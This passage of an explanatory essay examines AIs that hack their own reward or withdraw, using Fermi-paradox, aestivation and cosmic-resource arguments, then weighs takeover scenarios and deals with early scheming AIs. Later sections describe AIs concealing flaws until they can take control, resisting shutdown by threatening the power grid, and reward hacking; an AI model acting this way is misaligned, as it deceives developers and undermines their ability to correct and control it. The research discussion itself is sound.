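where M is half the radius of the black hole. The factor grows without limit as r approaches 3M, but so does the difference in gravity between a person's head and feet. Reiss and Feng calculate that people could comfortably live with a factor of about 100 near the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They would have to hold their orbit about 1,900 kilometres outside a limit that is itself some 19 million kilometres from the centre, and the orbit is unstable, so they could never stop correcting it. A machine that could stand 10,000 times as much stretching could reach a factor of about 10,000.

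Reiss and Feng think that a civilisation able to use all the energy of one star could build ships so fast that time on board would pass 10,000 times more slowly than outside. The ships could cross the galaxy in about nine years, as measured on board, but they would be very vulnerable. At that speed, a one-gram pebble would hit a ship with the energy of about 200 megatons of TNT, so an enemy might need only to scatter gravel in its path.

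Enemies could also appear with almost no warning. The 250 years in which humanity went from early steam engines to spacecraft would last about nine days on such a ship. According to Reiss and Feng, these two dangers strongly support the "dark forest" hypothesis, on which civilisations hide from one another and may attack any they find, because they can't be sure who is peaceful. A civilisation in slowed time might destroy primitive neighbours it had no quarrel with, because it couldn't count on reacting in time later.

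The danger from rivals comes from slowing down rather than from turning inward. An AI that sped up its thinking would see its rivals develop in slow motion, so it could wait before responding. Smart lists travel into the future as one attraction of a black hole, but a civilisation that used one this way would slow down relative to its rivals and lose the extra time to respond that its fast computers had given it.

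### How little the silence tells us

The empty sky fits a galaxy with no other civilisations just as well as one full of withdrawn civilisations. Suppose someone starts out 50 percent confident that there are no others near enough to notice, 10 percent confident that there are some and that all of them have withdrawn, and 40 percent confident that some have visibly expanded. The empty sky rules out the last possibility, so her confidence that there are no others should rise to about 83 percent, and her confidence in withdrawal to about 17 percent. Absence is still five times as likely as withdrawal.

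She therefore has to choose between the two on other grounds, and absence requires fewer assumptions because it doesn't depend on any civilisation deciding to stay at home. Life, intelligence or lasting technology may be very rare. Ivliev cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who argued that biologists are so uncertain about the origin of life that we could easily be alone in the observable universe.

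Even with good evidence that AIs withdraw, we would know little about how a withdrawn AI would treat its neighbours. According to Ivliev's survey of the field, astronomers have looked for galaxies that glow with the waste heat of a civilisation using most of the galaxy's starlight, and have found no obvious cases. That is evidence against the existence of agents that take over whole galaxies. But such a search could not detect an AI that killed everyone on its planet, covered the surface with solar panels and then spent a billion years enjoying its own reward, because it would be far too faint.

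## A civilisation that waits for a colder universe

An AI that lives in its own simulations might be content with one planet's sunlight, or it might want far more energy. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest on physical grounds that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would spread over a large region of space, then shut down and wait for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the biologists' word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as another solution to the Fermi paradox.

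### The cost of erasing a bit

Their argument starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Before erasure, a bit of memory might be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is certainly 0, so the memory has become more orderly. Total disorder, or entropy, can't decrease, so something else must become more disordered, usually by absorbing heat. A joule of heat adds more entropy to a cold object than to a warm one, so erasing a bit takes less energy in cold surroundings.

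Erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At 3 K, close to the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to erase up to about 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second at 3 K.

This is an ideal bound, and getting rid of the heat is one obstacle to reaching it. To radiate the Sun's whole output at 3 K into today's sky, which is at about 2.7 K, a sphere would need a radius of nearly half a light year. A sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would run at about 390 K and allow less than 1 percent as many erasures as the one at 3 K. A mind that wanted to get the most out of a single star might therefore take up an enormous space.

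### The gain from waiting

The expansion of the universe stretches and cools the background radiation. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will reach its minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by a faint glow that accelerating expansion produces. Today's temperature, about 3 K, is some 10³⁰ times as high, so a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. If a civilisation could turn matter entirely into energy, the Earth alone could power more computing in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

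The practical gain is much smaller, even by Sandberg and colleagues' own figures. At the minimum temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters, would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate the heat from one erasure. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause most of the errors and further cooling doesn't help. The gain over 3 K is then a factor of about 300 million. If matter decays after about 10³³ years, the civilisation must burn its fuel faster, so it runs hotter and the gain falls to about 400,000.

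When a civilisation is much warmer than the sky, its temperature depends on how fast it uses energy and the surface area from which it radiates heat. Using energy 10,000 times more slowly lowers its temperature tenfold, so the same fuel allows ten times as many erasures. Quadrupling its radius halves its temperature, which doubles the number of erasures. It would therefore benefit from more space even if its fuel supply were fixed.

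Only an extremely patient agent would wait this long. With a discount factor of 0.999 a year, an agent would turn down a 10³⁰-fold gain if it had to wait more than about 69,000 years. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for that gain is worthwhile only if the agent's yearly discount rate and its yearly risk of losing the fuel add up to less than about 1 in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an agent could switch itself off, so that the wait would seem to take no time. That helps if the agent discounts by the time it experiences, but others could still steal the fuel.

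### What the sleepers would guard

The hypothesis rests on six assumptions:

- Some civilisations matured long before ours.
- They can spread over large volumes and control what is there.
- They can coordinate well enough to keep their own factions in line.
- They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
- At least some of them choose to aestivate.
- We would find it hard to see them while they slept.

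A civilisation that slept without protection might wake to find that latecomers had used its fuel, so Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on guard. The machines would stop the civilisation's own members from starting early, and stop invaders and young civilisations from reducing the territory's value. They might, for example, forbid anyone to launch self-replicating probes. The sleepers might leave a young civilisation alone at first, but eventually they would have to limit its technology or bring it into their own system. Their control over others could extend across many galaxies while they slept and used almost no energy.

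The sleepers could also let the stars burn. A star like the Sun turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into radiation over its lifetime, so they would lose very little by waiting if they can convert any kind of matter into energy. This matters for the hypothesis because a civilisation that put out stars or enclosed them on a large scale would be easy to notice.

But 0.07 percent of the Sun is more than 200 times the mass of the Earth. The loss is also more serious for an agent that can get energy only by fusing hydrogen. Fusion releases about 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, so such an agent would lose around a tenth of its usable energy.

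A commenter in an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* questioned why the sleepers would stop an impatient neighbour from using starlight that they don't mind losing. One answer is that the neighbour may go on to use the matter too, which the sleepers are saving as fuel. But they could tolerate a neighbour who used only the light, so they wouldn't need to kill everyone in their territory to protect that fuel.

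### The case against waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation has no reason to wait. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a computer must release its entropy into the background radiation, but it can put the entropy elsewhere.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot block of metal and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and move the unwanted entropy into the cold block until both blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the two blocks can hold. The temperature of the sky makes no difference, so the civilisation can erase as many bits now as in a trillion years. The universe is still full of objects at different temperatures that a civilisation can use in this way.

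Waiting does help once everything the civilisation owns is at the same temperature, because the sky is then the only colder place left. If its store of matter is at temperature R and the sky is at T, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

R/T − 1 − ln(R/T).

With the store at 300 K and the sky at 3 K, this comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky has cooled to 0.03 K, the figure rises to about 9,990, more than a hundred times as much. A civilisation that used its store immediately would cool it to 3 K and then gain almost nothing more as the sky cooled further.

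Even at that stage, the civilisation could build a large box, trap some of the background radiation in it and use it as a new place to put entropy. It could repeat this for as long as it found matter to build boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the civilisation has no reason to wait while any matter within its reach is unclaimed or not yet used up. In their view, the cooling sky gives it another reason to seize matter, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

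Sandberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that a civilisation can use forms of order other than stored energy to erase information, but thought that creating a supply would take work unless one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues reply that plenty exists in nature. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly, though that doesn't mean he accepted their criticism. The general point Bennett and colleagues make seems right, but they admit that they used a very simple model of the background radiation, and that a more realistic one might undermine both arguments.

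If the critics are right, a computing civilisation would leave less for others than the original hypothesis suggests. A gain of 10³⁰ would let a patient agent do an immense amount of computing with a single planet, but without that gain it would need more matter to do more. It would also have no reason to let starlight escape while it slept, since it could use that energy now without giving up anything later.

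### One star or a hundred billion

How much more matter an agent would want depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose it has one star and could acquire a galaxy of 10¹¹ similar stars. At 3 K, its ideal limit would rise from 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ to 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ bit erasures a second. The table compares three agents, and its last column shows the highest risk of ending up with zero utility that each would accept for the galaxy.

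| The agent's utility | Effect of gaining the galaxy | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to erasures per second | Rises 10¹¹-fold | Almost 100% |
| Logarithm (base 10) of erasures per second | Rises from 49.1 to 60.1, or about 22% | 18% |
| Already at its ceiling with one star | No change | 0% |

The 22 percent depends on where the logarithmic agent's utility is zero, which in the table is at one erasure a second. If the agent needed 10⁴⁰ erasures a second to reach zero, the galaxy would raise its utility from 9.1 to 20.1, or about 121 percent, and the agent would accept a much larger risk.

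The logarithmic agent gains 0.3 from a second star and the same 0.3 from going from 50 billion stars to 100 billion. Once it owned the galaxy, it could give half away and lose only 0.5 percent of its utility. Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that the first civilisation to colonise the universe might have a utility function like this. It would care more about surviving than about getting more computing power, and it might leave latecomers a trillionth of its territory out of kindness or as part of a bargain.

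But that agent's utility never stops rising, so it would take the whole galaxy if it could do so safely and had no other reason to hold back. Only the third agent has no use for a second star as fuel, though it might still want one to protect the first, much as Byrnes's AI might want more than a button and a power source. Sandberg and colleagues think that civilisations with bounded utility that stay at home might be common, but they call this strategy risky because expanding civilisations may be nearby.

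### How much an agent could reach

An agent that did want more could start with few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how one civilisation might send probes to every galaxy it could reach. Machines would first build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They would turn the material into solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, which would power more mining. With this feedback, they could take Mercury apart in about 31 years.

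The collectors would then power the probes' launch. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow the probe on arrival. The calculation assumes that the collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and that half of that energy goes into the probes' motion.

| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
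| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. If space held ten times as many large dust grains, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to our own.

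They also argue that a civilisation might send probes everywhere even if it had no use for the universe. It might want to stop its own dissidents from escaping, or to stop other civilisations from gaining resources to use against it. The probes could do this without building anything conspicuous, so an inward-looking civilisation might control billions of galaxies and use almost none of them.

The expansion of space limits how far any probe or signal can go. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we can still affect, which has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are now. *A Map of the Universe*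 estimates that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total. If the logarithmic agent could somehow use all of them, its utility would rise from 49.1 to about 70.4.

About three galaxies a year move beyond our reach. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so an agent that delayed its expansion by a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent of what it could reach.

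A much longer delay would put matter outside the Local Group out of reach, because the expansion of the universe will cut off access to it in about 150 billion years. The universe will still be far above its lowest temperature then, since cooling even to 10⁻⁸ K will take about 270 billion years. A civilisation that wants to use that matter for computing in the cold era must therefore collect it before going dormant.

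These limits assume that dark energy will keep accelerating the universe's expansion, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but Ord warns that this isn't settled. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that if we could already see another civilisation expanding, it would almost certainly also limit our eventual territory.

### How large one mind could be

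A single mind might not be able to use most of this territory, because its parts need to communicate. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages two galaxies can exchange before expansion separates them for good. Our galaxy and NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, have time for about 2,770, counting each direction separately. Our galaxy and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster have time for about 70, too few for the two plausibly to be parts of one mind.

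Some colonies could never report home at all. Let D be the distance that light leaving today could eventually cover, on a scale that leaves out the expansion of space. A probe moving at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of this to reach a galaxy at distance R, and a signal home uses another R. A colony can therefore send a message home only if

R/v + R ≤ D, or R ≤ vD/(1 + v).

If the probe didn't have to report back, it could reach a distance of vD. The colonies that can send a message home therefore fill 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume, which is half at 26 percent of light speed and about an eighth close to light speed.

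This limits an argument by Bostrom that Olson quotes. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still gather resources from across the cosmos, to calculate how best to use nearby resources and to build stronger fortifications. Olson replies that resources too far away for anything to be sent back are worthless to such an agent, so it should stop expanding at that distance. But an eighth of the final volume still contains hundreds of millions of galaxies, so distance alone would not keep the agent's expansion small.

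The agent could also try to bring matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could in principle gather about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. It would bring home less than 8 percent of the mass it could reach, because it would use the rest as fuel. If it couldn't use gas and dark matter as fuel, it would gather roughly a hundred times less. Either way, it would convert a substantial part of the mass of whole galaxies into radiation, which astronomers would probably notice.

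Even a mind spread across only one supercluster would think very slowly, because a signal takes about 326 million years to cross that distance. If matter lasts for 10³⁴ years, such a mind could still send more than 10²⁵ signals from one side to the other in sequence. A brain whose parts exchanged a hundred signals a second would need about three million billion years to send that many. So an agent that measured its life by the number of thoughts it had, and faced no outside threats, might accept the delay. An agent with rivals would have a strong reason to stay compact, because an enemy could destroy much of it before the rest found out.

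A compact mind could also reduce its energy needs with reversible computing. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, but a computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then running every step backwards until its memory is back in its original state. In principle the calculation itself need not release any heat. The computer would still have to erase bits to correct errors and to reuse memory filled with answers.

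Reversible computing reduces the need for energy more than the need for matter. The computer needs matter to store its intermediate results. Bennett and colleagues add that it loses energy to something like friction, but less per step the more slowly it runs. If it ran at half the speed with twice as many parts working at once, it could do the same amount of work with half the frictional loss. But the extra parts would take up more space, so signals would take longer to travel between them.

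Whether this trade is worth making depends on what the agent wants to compute. If each step in its experience depends on the state of the whole mind, long delays are a serious drawback, and distant matter is useful mainly for backups and protection. Sandberg and colleagues contrast this with a civilisation that wants many separate minds to be happy. Those minds don't need to communicate, so the civilisation could keep filling galaxies with them even after the galaxies had lost contact with one another.

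## A withdrawn AI among humans and other AIs

A withdrawn AI might leave a great deal of matter and energy unused. Who would get them depends on how much the AI wants and whether people and other AIs are strong enough to stop it from taking more.

### Four scenarios

If the AI wants little and others are stronger, people keep almost everything. An AI that runs in a company's data centre and has set its own reward to the maximum uses some electricity, and its developers can turn it off. But an AI that foresees being turned off has a reason to become stronger, so people may not stay stronger than it.

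If the AI wants unlimited resources but others are stronger, it gets only what they allow. It may do useful work in exchange for computing power and seem content. People keep the rest as long as they stay ahead, but every improvement they make to the AI shrinks their lead. It could also join forces with other AIs that want more than people will give them.

If the AI wants little and others are weaker, it could take one star and leave the rest, but nobody could force it to stop there. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons to expect it to take more. The AI may have many wants, and a single one that it can never satisfy is enough to make it use everything within reach. A diver who runs out of air wants oxygen desperately but stops caring about it once she has enough,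 while she may also want to improve the world, which she could always do more to achieve.

Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would start its work on Earth. It might strip the planet because the planet was nearest, even if it could have met its needs elsewhere. People have endangered chimpanzees in much the same way. Few wish them harm, but people want land and timber, and they have kept clearing forest despite already having plenty of land.

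The comparison is most worrying for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, because a little care might be enough to change the outcome. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models how much an AI would need to care about people for both sides to benefit from an agreement. The amount depends on the ratio between what one more unit of resources is worth to the AI and what it is worth to people who have just enough to reach a baseline. If the AI can satisfy its goal, this ratio has an upper limit, and so does the care required.

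To see why, suppose an AI can take whatever it likes, and a unit is worth 1 to it and 20 to people. If it gives people's welfare a weight of 0.1, leaving them the unit is worth 2 to it, so it leaves the unit. If the weight is 0.01, leaving the unit is worth only 0.2, so the AI takes it. The paper adds that as an AI becomes more independent of people, it loses less by giving them less. An agreement could therefore break down even if the AI's goals never changed.

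If the AI wants unlimited resources and others are weaker, people keep only what it can't reach or has a reason to leave them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that such an AI might still treat people tolerably well while it benefits from what they produce, much as a ruler who expects to collect taxes for decades wants the country to prosper. It might commit to not seizing people's property, so that they would invest more and it could take a share of a larger output.

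This reason for restraint applies only to a patient AI. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and the AI can either take 30 every year or seize 300 once and leave them unable to produce anything. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, taking 30 every year is worth 30/(1 − 0.99) = 3,000 units to the AI, so it lets people keep producing. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 60, so the AI seizes the 300. Impatience can make an agent less willing to start a risky war, but here it makes the agent more destructive. Even a patient AI would lose this reason for restraint once its own machines could make better use of people's land and energy.

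In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading arguments that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to seek power. He concludes that none establishes a strong enough version of this claim to predict that AI will disempower humanity. His criticism matters most for an AI that wants little, because one that wants unlimited resources already has an obvious motive for seeking power.

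### Developers keep the AIs that go on working

As long as developers can retrain or replace any system that stalls, the AIs in use will be a biased sample of all the AIs developers build. Suppose a company trains 100 systems, finds that 60 only raise their own reward, and releases the other 40. Someone who studied only the released systems might conclude that AIs never withdraw.

But developers can select only for what an AI does while they are watching. The 40 might include some that want outcomes in the world, some that want reward but can't yet reach it, and some that have learned to hide what they do. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, retells a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that shows how the last kind could arise. An AI called Alex wants reward and sometimes conceals flaws in its work to get it. Its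 developers catch and penalise some of this concealment, which teaches Alex to avoid whatever they are likely to catch. Eventually they see no misbehaviour, and Alex takes control once it is confident of succeeding.

Selection could also remove AIs that are easy to satisfy. An AI that already has what it wants may give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Developers could train it to keep trying, but Redwood Research warns that this might make the AI harder to satisfy, or make it stop caring about rewards that are easy to provide.

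### Is a hackable reward a safety device?

Some people have argued that preventing reward tampering could make AI more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a short online post, suggests that an advanced AI would usually "brick" itself, or make itself useless, by raising its own reward and ignoring everything else. On this view, an AI that learns early how to hack its reward will stall before it can defeat its designers. If researchers make tampering very difficult, the AI may keep improving until it is dangerous.

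The fuse protects people only if the AI finds the hack before it can do serious damage. That is plausible for an AI that wants immediate reward and can edit its own code. An AI that learns to plan for the distant future before it gains access to its reward could prepare its defences first.

The AI would also have to stay harmless afterwards, but it would still have a reason to protect its hacked reward. If a reward-seeker judged changes to itself by its present forecasts, it would have a reason to hack its reward but not those forecasts. Altering them so that it always predicted its reward was safe might spare it the work of protecting the reward, but would not prevent a power cut.

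Even if every AI that hacked its reward became harmless, developers would try again with a new design. If 90 percent of designs stalled in this way, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 designs kept going (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Companies want AIs that work, so they would try to prevent stalling even if every safety researcher refused to help. Stalling might give people some time, but they couldn't rely on it.

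The argument is right that fixing reward tampering can have a drawback. When an AI openly hacks its reward, its developers can see that their training has gone wrong. If they only make the hack harder, they may lose that warning without changing the AI's goals.

### What it would cost to satisfy an AI

People could also try giving an AI what it wants. This would require few resources if the AI's utility were bounded, or if extra resources quickly lost their value to it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be like this. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and in many circumstances it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a rebellion that might fail.

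Let p be the AI's chance of taking over, t its confidence that people will pay what they promise, and u(x) its utility from a share x of the universe. If it gets nothing when a rebellion fails or people break their promise, it should accept the offer when

t × u(x) > p × u(1).

The table shows the smallest share of the universe that would satisfy each of two AIs. The first AI's utility is proportional to its share. The second's is x/(x + 0.001), where x is its share, so a thousandth of the universe gives it about half its maximum utility.

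| Chance of taking over | Trust in the payment | Price if utility is proportional | Price if utility is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 60% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

*Risk-Averse AIs* uses the case in the top row to explain why it is hard to pay off an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that AIs with bounded utility need so little to satisfy them that failing to make them a credible offer would waste an enormous amount of value. The table supports this for an AI with an even chance of taking over. But the required payment rises ninetyfold when that chance reaches 99 percent, and no payment works if the AI thinks people are less likely to keep their promise than it is to win.

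Redwood Research describes how developers might decide what to pay an AI whose wants are inexpensive to satisfy. On real tasks, they would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, and look for the payment that made it indifferent. They would then pay that amount after every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control. For example, they could give a high score to an AI that wanted one, and the score need not affect the version in use. An AI with only inexpensive wants would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence in being paid. If it were 90 percent confident, it would need a chance of success above about 89 percent.

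Developers would still have to find out what the AI wants. When Redwood Research tried a simple version of the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it charity donations among other things, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. An AI might also conceal an ambitious goal behind wants that are cheap to satisfy. If nine-tenths of its motivation came from cheap wants and the rest from a desire for power, then once the cheap wants were satisfied, the desire for power would drive its behavior, restrained mainly by the fear of losing the payments. Redwood Research therefore recommends the scheme mostly for early AIs and doesn't expect it to restrain one vastly more powerful than humanity.

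Developers could instead give an AI a preference that they understand and can easily satisfy. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests making an AI want a tungsten cube to stay on the desk of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and value each year of this 21 percent less than the year before. The first three years would then account for half of the cube's total value to the AI. Satisfying this preference wouldn't interfere with training, as offering the AI reward might. But the AI would probably still crave reward in addition to the cube.

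### Why a deal might fail

AIs have good reason to doubt human promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a lot of control over what an AI believes. Developers can train an AI on invented documents until it accepts a false claim, so it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test.

An AI that believes the offer may still worry about losing the payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a bank account that people open for an AI. The AI has no legal right to the money, so they could take it back once they had the AI's help. The post favours payments that the AI can check immediately and people can't reverse. These would suit an AI that cares only about its present task. But a patient wirehead wants its reward to continue for centuries, and a company can't make binding promises for people who haven't been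 born.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for AIs and represent their interests. The foundation is for AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over and expect more capable ones to replace them. Even an AI that wanted the whole universe might accept a small share, because it would probably get nothing otherwise. In return, it could reveal its own sabotage or help make its successors safe. People would release most of the money later, when they had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its word. The delay would also give the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control, since otherwise the foundation might never pay.

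*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that if an AI would be satisfied by something that costs developers almost nothing, it might be wrong to withhold it. But if developers provide it unconditionally, they have little left to offer in exchange for good behaviour.

Better ways of making binding promises would help both sides, but they would also make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship. An AI that wanted only one data centre might commit itself to wrecking the power grid if anyone switched the data centre off. If everyone believed the threat, nobody would do so deliberately, but an accidental power cut could still trigger an attack that nobody wanted.

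### Surviving on a tiny share

If a powerful AI left people anything, it might be very little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive and live well if AI development continues on its present course, but with almost none of the resources it could have had. The essay assumes that AIs will care at least slightly about people, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Keeping humanity alive would then take so few of their resources that they would have no reason to let it die out.

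The essay still describes this as a great loss. About four billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a humanity with only one star would have one part in 4 × 10²⁰ of the total. Nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge, because there wouldn't be enough matter to build one. Humanity's small store of resources would also limit how long people and their civilisation could last after the stars had burned out.

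Someone who wants as many good lives as possible would lose nearly everything, while someone who mainly wants the people alive today to have long and comfortable lives might lose very little. The essay favours waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, before building superintelligence. In that time, galaxies making up about one part in five million of the reachable universe would move out of reach. But people alive today would probably miss whatever benefits a safe superintelligence might have brought them.

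Some commenters doubt that even the tiny share is safe. The Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, equivalent to about $45 from a $100 billion fortune. One commenter points out that billionaires don't give that much to everyone who would like it. Others reply that people do spend money on saving endangered species, and that humanity is a single, conspicuous thing to save. This is a fair reply, but preserving humanity needn't mean preserving anyone now alive. The essay's author accepts that a stingy AI could let everyone die, keep their genetic data and cultural records, and recreate humanity when convenient.

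### Who takes what the AI leaves

If a withdrawn AI settled around one star and wanted nothing else, the rest of the galaxy would go to whoever could reach and hold it. That might be a second AI that wants everything, so people wouldn't necessarily get it. As with civilisations that turn inward, a single exception could take everything the others left unclaimed.

The withdrawn AI might lose its own star too. Suppose it and a rival start with equal resources that can grow by 10 percent a year, but it uses half of each year's growth for pleasant experiences. After a century, the rival has about 105 times as much. The AI could avoid this by growing first and enjoying itself later, if it were patient enough. It could also stay small safely if defence were much easier than attack. But if it devoted everything to its experience and had no defences, it would survive only as long as nobody wanted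 its resources.

Competition could also destroy much of what the rivals were competing for. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who settle around a star, build more ships and send them to further stars. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose way of living spreads them fastest. Suppose one group uses a tenth of each system's resources to launch ships and advances at an average of 50 percent of light speed, while another uses nine-tenths and averages 51 percent. After a million years, the second group is 10,000 light years ahead, so it reaches new stars first and leaves little behind at each one.

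The race might be less wasteful if ships could travel very long distances between stops. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, which gives selection many generations to favour the fastest. If ships flew directly between galaxies, there would be few generations, though rivals might still devote many resources to speed. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Without coordination, those who want to develop space slowly and carefully would lose it to those who don't.

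One way to prevent such a race is to decide who owns what before it starts. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, revive the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 proposal for an Inheritance Day, on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of all the unclaimed resources in space. With four billion reachable galaxies and about eight billion people, each share would be about half a galaxy. Peterson and colleagues argue that people will need such capital once AI has made their skills worthless. Owners could trade distant matter to an AI for something they wanted sooner.

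Peterson and colleagues compare this with homesteading, in which people come to own land by settling it. Homesteaders spend resources on getting there first, which adds nothing to the land's value. If ownership is clear from the start and trading costs little, property should end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it first. Since nobody has experience of managing half a galaxy, they would keep most of each share in trust and release it gradually. They admit that nobody knows how to define equal shares when people value different parts of space differently.

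There is a case for agreeing early, while nobody knows who will lead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building the first superintelligence. Both may prefer a guaranteed half of space to a gamble for all of it, but once one country has built it, that country has no selfish reason to share.

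An agreement would do little to restrain an AI that could safely ignore it. Drexler's plan relied on "active shields", automatic defences that would protect people from attack and theft. An AI that wanted only a small, secure share might make a good guard, since it would gain little by stealing what it protected. But it would have to be strong enough to defeat any rival and keep watch over all the territory people owned, so it could not withdraw very far.
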